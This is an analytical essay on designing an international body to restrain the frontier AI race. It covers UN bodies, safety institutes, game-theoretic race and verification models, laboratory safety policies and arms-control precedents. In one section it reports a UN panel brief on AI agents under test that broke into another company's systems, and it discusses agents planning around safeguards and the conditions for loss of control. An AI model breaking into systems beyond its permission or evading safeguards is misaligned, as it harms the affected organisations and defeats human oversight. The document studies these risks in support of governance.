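# Designing an International Body to Restrain the AI Race

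## What such a body would do, and what exists in December 2026

An international body for frontier AI would let states agree on limits to the development of the most capable AI systems and check one another's compliance. It could be an agency with inspectors, or a looser arrangement with little more than a treaty secretariat, the small permanent staff that serves a treaty's parties. No such body exists in December 2026. Governments do have a UN scientific panel, an annual UN conference, a network of national testing institutes and a series of summits. All of these date from November 2023 or later, and any new body will have to develop from them or alongside them.

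The reason for wanting such a body is that AI developers who would prefer to slow down may each be unwilling to do so first. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which at present include Anthropic's latest Claude models. A laboratory is a company or state organisation that develops frontier AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Two laboratories may each prefer slowing down together and doing more safety work to rushing together. But each likes slowing down alone least of all, because its rival would then build the same dangerous system anyway and win the customers as well. So both rush. Some may privately like best to rush while the other waits, which makes things worse, but the problem arises even among developers who sincerely want to go slower. This situation, in which each developer cuts safety or speeds up because it expects rivals to do so, is called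 race dynamics. For example, a laboratory might cut its planned eight weeks of tests to three because of a rumour that a competitor is about to release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk, but none of them helped to fill in the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that the race "is not a law of nature", and that the companies, which had said they would slow down if they could, are able to do so. Bengio is right that each company can slow itself down, but an international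 body is needed to address the pace of its rivals, which no company controls.

### Six jobs

An international body can have six main jobs, which can be split among several organisations. Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, addressed the Security Council at that September meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests, which give concrete examples of most of these jobs.

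- Assessing risk: gathering evidence on what current systems can do and how they fail, so that governments argue from the same facts.
- Setting standards. Altman wanted common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, and Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control.
- Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. An inspector who compares a data centre's declared work with the records of its chips is verifying. Amodei asked for systems that would let states check both capabilities and commitments.
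- Enforcement, which means attaching a cost to a breach.
- Responding to incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, Altman for secure channels to pass on warnings, and Delangue for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the logs of everything an AI agent did.
- Sharing benefits: money, training or access for countries that have no laboratory of their own, partly so that they have a reason to join.

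Nobody in Xinhua's account wanted to give an international body the job of enforcement. The closest proposal was Bengio's call for governments to license frontier AI, which Stanciuc reported. The day after the meeting, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, went further in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). His demands included licences, criminal liability for executives and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets, but he addressed them to each country separately.

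Verification and enforcement both need a measurable quantity, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days use about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Open-weight models, such as the Chinese Kimi models, have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Once released, they have no such physical footprint, and inspectors cannot recall the copies.

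The count can also become outdated. Suppose a treaty restricts every training run above a certain amount of compute, and two years later a laboratory reaches the same dangerous ability with a tenth of that amount. Every party still complies, but the treaty no longer covers the danger. A body in this position has lost institutional coherence. A body is coherent when its rules still cover the danger that prompted them, its members interpret those rules the same way, and it makes decisions before the facts change. Existing forums fall short on all three points, to different degrees.

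### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, appointed by the Assembly, who serve in a personal capacity. Its first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The panel's release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes its mandate as producing annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter thematic briefs on emerging issues. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the mandate excludes military AI.

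UN staff help the panel with logistics but do not direct its science, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. This freedom is unusual; on the UN's climate panel, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line. It also helps the AI panel work quickly, and the first thematic brief came out about two months after the incident it analysed. The panel cannot tell governments which limit to adopt. It also cannot enter laboratories, so what it learns about the inside of a company depends on what the company publishes or agrees to hand over.

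Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel's first brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that the panel itself was opaque. The first charge is only half fair, because the panel's release gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, though it calls the way companies train AI agents the graver concern. That ranking matters to anyone drafting a treaty. Domestic liability law may deal with much of the problem if the cause is careless companies, but if the training methods themselves produce agents that pursue their own goals, international standards would have to govern how laboratories train them. The complaint about opacity could prove more damaging, because a panel without powers can persuade governments only as far as they trust the way it works.

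The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to every state. Secretary-General António Guterres said in a September 2025 speech, according to a United Nations transcript, that the two bodies should give every country a seat at the table and reduce fragmentation. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel's Preliminary Report appeared around the time of the meeting. It presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). At the Dialogue, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency.

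Two of those four concern benefit-sharing, and judging by their titles, none addresses how fast laboratories build frontier systems. The Dialogue's strength is that it includes everyone, but it has no binding power and meets so rarely that a danger that appears in August may not be discussed there for most of a year.

### The safety institutes and the summits

State-backed organisations called AI safety institutes do the hands-on testing of advanced models. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, at the time of the first AI summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. The other members were Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union, but not China. In July 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for cybersecurity risks and leaks of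 sensitive information. Any common standard would depend on this kind of work, which no UN body does.

Most of the institutes test models with the companies' consent, and many companies withheld early access to their best models during the institutes' first months. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The institutes also differ widely in funding and staff. The forerunner of Britain's institute began with £100 million and the American institute with $10 million, while Japan's has employed about 23 people.

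More worryingly, the members no longer agree on what the network is for. In 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. (In October 2026 it changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The network dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It can still compare test methods, but it seems unlikely to become a regulator while the US institute, one of its two founders, is charged with guarding against similar regulation.

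The summits drifted in the same way, and sooner. A summit can start something quickly, but it has no means of holding participants to it. The summits' most durable product is the institutes. The summits have no treaty or permanent staff, so each host sets a new agenda. Britain called the 2023 meeting a safety summit, but the February 2025 meeting in Paris was an "action" summit, and the US sent no one from its safety institute. Vice President JD Vance put growth ahead of safety there, and neither the US nor Britain signed the final statement.

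### The UN week of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI had become a main subject of UN politics. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, but only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 21 September, as leaders were arriving, the panel published its brief on a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering an autonomous AI system, keeping it within limits or shutting it down. Bengio named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel warned that "the traditional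 model of safeguarding is unravelling", because safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. The most relevant finding for an international body is that a local failure of an AI agent can spread across borders, so safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company management.

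Finland and Norway also led a group of 22 countries that day in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre. Before that principle can serve as a limit, someone still has to specify how an inspector would measure control.

Two days later, France convened a Security Council briefing, the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject concerned the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Altman told the members that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

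The governments at the meeting agreed on much less than the speakers did. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by Xinhua's Chinese service (尚 and 谭, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, and warned against cliques that force other countries to take sides. China has also proposed a world AI organisation. The Security Council is the only UN organ that can bind every state, but each of its five permanent members has a veto, and two of them, Russia and the United States, argued at this meeting for keeping control national.

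Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". None of these exists yet, and Guterres is about to leave office.

### Why the United States objects

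The American refusal predates the September meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate US policy on AI, as the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* summarizes his remarks. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made the economic argument in June 2026 at a summit of American partners in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports him saying that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, and that a country's ability to contribute to the next breakthrough is what makes it sovereign.

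In September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and Kratsios explained why to the Council. Kratsios said that worries about control are no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said the US wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits, and that talks among states must not "drift toward global governance". Instead, he urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

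The practical objections to a new world body are serious. National governments already have courts, regulators and legal authority over the laboratories on their soil, while a new body would start with none of these. Early rules might also freeze a technology that could do a great deal of good. But sharing best practices does nothing for a developer or state that would slow down if its rival did too. Bengio told the Council that the threat was one "that none can contain alone", and national expertise alone cannot solve that problem.

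Washington is refusing only an authority above states. The same autumn, it reached a limited deal with China on AI incidents and, at home, obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in the White House Accord. Its position rules out, for now, a universal body with powers to verify and enforce, but leaves room for incident warnings, shared tests and agreements among a few governments.

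### Britain's plan for the G20

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement in 2027, while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies, and he presents the country as an impartial mediator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that the aim was a single set of global standards.

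The G20 has some merit as a forum because it includes the United States, China and Russia, and about twenty leaders can bargain in a way that 193 cannot. But it works by consensus, so the American objection carries as much weight there as at the UN, and it has no permanent staff, so somebody else would have to do the checking.

The plan has little content so far. Asked which aspects of AI security it would prioritise, the government replied on 27 November that it wanted to address "the most critical risks to drive adoption and enable growth", and that details would follow the G20 summit in Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, Burnham urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office has confirmed that the leaders themselves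 will meet in Manchester in November 2027 (*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026), fourteen months after the panel's warning about safeguards.

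## How a race lowers safety, and what changes the incentive

Two laboratories can both rush even though each would rather go slowly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how much safety they give up by doing so, and later researchers have extended this work. The model leaves out almost everything about real AI development, and its percentages are not forecasts, but it shows which features of a race reduce safety. An international body could change some of those features.

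### The basic model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The other teams' precautions don't affect this outcome because those teams never finish.

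A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all n teams face the same choice and settle on the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s.

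- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with watching a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = s·e. The gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They stop where s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n·e), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

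In these examples, μ = 1. Two teams with an enmity of 0.8 choose a safety level of s = 1/1.6 = 0.625, so the risk of disaster is 37.5%. With five teams and the same enmity, s falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety, and the risk is zero. In all three cases, the teams judge the danger correctly and choose their safety level deliberately.

The formula also shows why a promise of good behaviour is fragile. The gain from a cut rises with s, because winning is worth more when the AI is likely to work, so the temptation to cut is greatest when everyone is being careful. If the two teams in the first example both promised complete safety, either could gain 0.8 for every 0.5 it lost by making a small cut.

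An international body has some influence over two of the three quantities that set the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering e, the enmity between teams, by sharing technology and building trust, and lowering n, the number of teams, by encouraging them to merge. Merging laboratories would also concentrate power, which the model leaves out. The third quantity, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and the technology largely fixes it. A binding agreement would instead take the choice of safety level, s, away from the individual team.

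### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 0.8, μ = 1 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

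Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that knows its position also knows when cutting corners would help it. If capabilities are private, a team takes risks when it is weak, but it can then win only if its rivals are also weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and close races stay fairly common. Public knowledge is therefore the most harmful in the second row, though in the first row it is slightly less harmful than private knowledge.

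Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public knowledge of capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge, depending on how much luck there is in the race. In their model, a state with score k beats a rival with score k′ with probability exp(m·k)/(exp(m·k) + exp(m·k′)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, at m = 6 an advantage of 0.1 in score gives a 65% chance of winning, and at very high m the model becomes the earlier one, in which the higher score always wins. In their simulated example, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that, because cutting corners then adds little to a state's chance of winning and a state that sees it is far behind stops competing.

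The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik gave the Americans accurate information about a close race, and they sped up. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases do not test it.

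The result is a reason for a body that evaluates AI systems not to publish a ranking of laboratories' unreleased models. A ranking would show each laboratory how small a cut in safety would let it overtake the next one, and it would do the most harm late in a close race. Publishing findings about dangers and safety methods carries much less of this risk, as does stating only that a party is within the agreed limit. When a government wrongly believes that it is far behind, as the US government did in 1957, the body could correct it confidentially.

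Secrecy can make an agreement between firms harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), studies two firms that try to hold each other to a safe pace. It finds that hidden internal models make this harder, because a firm can build up a larger advantage before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model have no such agreement to protect. So a body has good reason to avoid rankings at any time, but its inspectors need to see what laboratories have not released.

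### Rivals who fall behind

The 2013 model has only one move. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets states wait and learn over time how to use a technology safely. A state that is far behind, or not very hostile to the leader, holds back from risky deployment unless it catches up. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind deploys despite the risk, because waiting means losing to a rival it fears. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls, so a gap between states can be more dangerous than a tie.

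There is also a little evidence from people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a government would act, but the result suggests that the pattern can occur even when players do not calculate perfectly.

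Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire, because states that had been holding back from a very dangerous technology may decide to use it once it becomes somewhat less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, found that faster progress in safety widens the range of conditions under which firms can restrain themselves. The results differ because the players use the progress differently. Fudenberg and Koh's restrained firms advance at exactly the speed of safety research, so when that research is faster, they give up less progress by restraining themselves. An agreement that ties the permitted level of capability to the state of safety research would therefore make restraint easier, whereas funding the research without any limit on capability risks encouraging states to use the dangerous technology.

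### How soon others must discover a breach

An agreement changes the incentives because the parties face each other again every month. Suppose a party that keeps the agreement earns R each month, and a party that cheats while the others comply earns a larger amount, T. The others discover the breach after L months, the detection time, and the agreement collapses. From then on everyone races and earns P, which is smaller than R. Each party values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff now.

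Keeping the agreement for good is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) until discovery, plus P·δ^L/(1 − δ) afterwards. Comparing the two, the agreement holds if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

As an illustration, suppose δ = 0.95, R = 3 and P = 1. If T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the agreement holds if cheating is detected within about 13 months. If the reward for cheating triples to T = 15, the right-hand side rises to about 0.86, and the time available for detection falls by more than three quarters, to about 3 months.

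Patience matters just as much. With δ = 0.99, the same two cases allow about 69 and 15 months. The discount factor also reflects a party's belief that the agreement will still matter next month. Short timelines therefore make every agreement harder to keep, because a government that expects AI to transform everything within a year has a low δ even if it is otherwise patient.

For their two firms, Fudenberg and Koh derived a similar condition that includes the risk of disaster. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and safety research moves at a fraction g of the top speed of development. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per unit of time whenever capability is ahead of safety.

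- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), no detection time is short enough. Racing pays better than restraint even for two firms that could trust each other.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, restraint can hold only if the delay before a rival's progress becomes visible is below a certain maximum.
- If λ is higher still, restraint can hold however long the delay.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Racing remains a possible outcome whatever the delay, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best to race as well. So besides good inspectors, an agreement needs parties who believe the danger is large and expect each other to comply. A government that thinks the risk is small is in the first case, and faster detection will not persuade it to join, though shared evidence about the risk might.

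Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good but learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. When the delay is very long, the firms can end up racing forever, because if one stopped, the other would respond too late. But at intermediate levels of trust, shortening the delay can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather the other stopped first. A common start date for a pause, with inspectors in place that day, would remove much of the reason to wait.

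### When one winner can end the game

The condition on δ^L assumes that punishment eventually arrives, so it fails if the cheater can win outright first. Suppose a party that cheats has a 10% chance each month of completing a system powerful enough to make it immune to any response. If it goes undetected for three months, it has a 27% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, it never receives the collapse payoff P and instead gains a permanent position, which could be worth far more than a few months of T. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 analysis of agreements enforced through AI chips, compares agreements by how much each would add to the first defector's chance of winning.

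*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During those 12 months, the leader can restart if it discovers that the follower is secretly advancing. With the payoffs that Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery in that time is enough to make cheating unattractive. This offers limited reassurance, because at that rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

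The time available also shrinks during the pause, even if both sides comply. Computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's example, so a country that breaks out later has more of it. The window falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and to 5.7 after two. A shorter window needs more monitoring, and from month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

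Gan's payoffs are assumptions, and changing them would change the dates, but the time available to catch a breach still seems to shrink as long as computing power keeps growing. A treaty that promises discovery within a year might be adequate when states sign it and useless a year later. In Gan's example, a breach that begins in month 12 and is discovered ten months later meets that standard, but by then the follower is already ahead. The treaty would need to shorten the detection time on a fixed schedule or end the pause earlier. Another option is to limit the growth of computing power, so that the available time shrinks more slowly.

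### Companies and countries

The race models apply to both companies and states, but a remedy that works for companies may not work for states. A government can impose the same rule on every company in its country, whereas an agreement between states has to be worth keeping for each of them.

A common rule on pace could make a race between companies much safer, according to a model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model follows three laboratories from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, figures that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a rule that sets the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Most of the difference comes from the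 contest for commercial leadership, and the rest from each laboratory bearing only part of the danger it creates.

Weaker measures do much less in this model. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still choose its speed, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If one laboratory slowed down alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, however, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals read them too.

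A national rule is not enough because of those foreign rivals. In Gan's model of two countries, some domestic rules lower the leading country's risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world. They slow the leader at the end of the process, when the follower can catch up with a very capable but less safe system. This result assumes that the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate, which may be too low. Still, a government that sets the pace for its own laboratories should check how the rule affects the gap with other countries, and an international body is the natural place to coordinate such rules.

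### The case for racing

Many people in Washington think the United States should try to win the AI race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches competent people at most mental tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes this approach and describes a widespread narrative that a race is already under way. If that is so, a country that slows down only lets someone else win.

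The better argument for racing is that a leader can use its lead, the time a follower needs to match its current capabilities, to improve safety. The models support this to a degree. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its gap to the runner-up divided by the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, a gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.8 gives complete safety. In Gan's two-country model, a leader with a year's lead could greatly reduce the risk without a treaty. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 27% if both pause for that long.

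A lead might also give a country bargaining power, since the leader has something to offer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as each side prefers the exchange to a race. A leader could make a generous offer of this kind, but it could equally decide that it no longer needs a deal.

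A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to pause, and the race gives the leader reasons not to. A laboratory with a foreign rival a year behind may have a domestic rival right behind it. In Gan's example, the leader can also pause for only about a year, while a joint pause can last longer. A two-year joint pause would lower the risk to 7%, assuming that the first country to finish makes the world safe for both. If the follower carries on regardless and finishes its own system, which could still be dangerous, the risk is 79%.

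Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win and that it might not be the United States. They also fear that a race would make war more likely, since states that expect to be overtaken, or to lose their nuclear deterrent, may act while they can. And if people lose control of the winning system, it will not matter much who built it. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case an American sprint could create the rival it is meant to beat. Albert Einstein misjudged a rival in a similar way. He urged the American government to work on the atomic bomb, but later said he would have done nothing for it had he known Germany would fail to build one.

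Supporters of racing can reply that China's intentions may change and that nobody could verify a promise to hold back. On the second point, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that verification never has to be certain, and that it can be less reliable the more both sides have to fear from a race. The detection-time condition gives the same result. With T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.95, lowering the collapse payoff P from 1 to −5 raises the permitted detection time from about 13 months to about 31. But less reliable verification is enough only if both governments believe the race is that dangerous and neither expects to win it outright before the other finds out.

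## How competitive pressure has undone commitments

In the race models, a party is most tempted to break a promise of complete safety when all its rivals are keeping it. Real promises have failed under the same pressure. Some parties rewrite the promise. Others follow its exact terms but compete over whatever it doesn't cover, cheat in secret, or withdraw. There are usually warning signs before these failures, and in one case below they appeared ten years before the promise ended.

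### Promises that depend on rivals

The main commitments in AI so far are safety policies that laboratories write for themselves. A typical policy sets thresholds, which are measured levels of capability or compute at which a duty or a ban begins. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the laboratory must protect it against theft to a stated standard. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. OpenAI published the first draft of its Preparedness Framework three months later. Both companies later revised their policies to make their restraint depend more on what other developers do.

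| Policy | When a rival's conduct loosens the promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | If another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
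| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Whenever a rival is ahead: Anthropic promises to delay development only if it leads the race and also thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |

OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its requirements only if it confirms that the danger has really changed, publicly admits that it is making an adjustment, judges that the adjustment adds little to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. This reasoning is sound for one company, because if a dangerous model is already on the market, a second one adds less danger than the first did. But if five laboratories all have such a clause, the least careful one sets the level for the other four, which need only stay a little above it.

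The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave up the unconditional promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy instead offers a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument for the change is serious, because a careful company that stops may leave the field to careless ones. But the same reasoning also drives the race, and every other laboratory can use it.

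An observer could have predicted this from the wording of the second version, which had already tied Anthropic's safeguards to another developer's conduct sixteen months before the third tied the pause itself to Anthropic's place in the race. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its next security standard so that it had to withstand attempted theft by a smaller range of company insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, because stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard, but revising a rule days before it takes effect still suggests how the company may treat the next one.

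Promises made to governments have done little better. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, but by late 2025 only twelve of the twenty had published a framework. xAI issued a draft on time, promised the final text within three months and missed that deadline. Nobody was assigned to check compliance at Seoul, so private groups did it. One of them, SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. These scores rate only the documents, and it is harder for an outsider to establish whether the companies follow them.

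### Competing over what the text leaves out

The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, shows how parties can obey a limit and still defeat its purpose. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union roughly froze the number of launchers each had for long-range nuclear missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines). Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, which made the limit easy to check. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

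SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so engineers on both sides put several separately targeted warheads on one missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, so 550 silos could hold 1,650 warheads and still count as 550 launchers. Stopping the race in launchers had some value, but the danger came from the warheads, and between 1970 and 1980 the United States roughly doubled its strategic warheads while the Soviet Union roughly tripled its own.

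Before SALT I was signed in 1972, there were public signs that the arms race would move to multiple warheads. The United States had flight-tested them in 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970. Negotiators discussed a ban that year, but the Americans wanted on-site inspection, which Moscow would not accept, and the Soviets, who had not yet tested such a system, offered a ban that still allowed testing. The parties to an agreement will probably compete next on whatever they are already funding but decline to limit in the text.

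A limit on training compute would encourage the same response. A laboratory that may not start a larger training run can use its chips for experiments to find algorithms that reach the same capability with less compute. The early sign would be a shift in how it divides its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose this division and that an independent auditor check it. In their example disclosure, 64% of the computing power goes to research on capabilities and 19% to serving customers. If a treaty capped training runs and the share for capabilities research then rose to 75%, the parties would know that the race had moved into that research.

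### Cheating in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in March 1975 with no inspectors or other means of verification. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, the network's deputy head, wrote after emigrating that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. That belief gave them a reason to carry on, and there were no inspectors who could have corrected it.

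In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged that account in 1980, but the remedy under the Biological Weapons Convention was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

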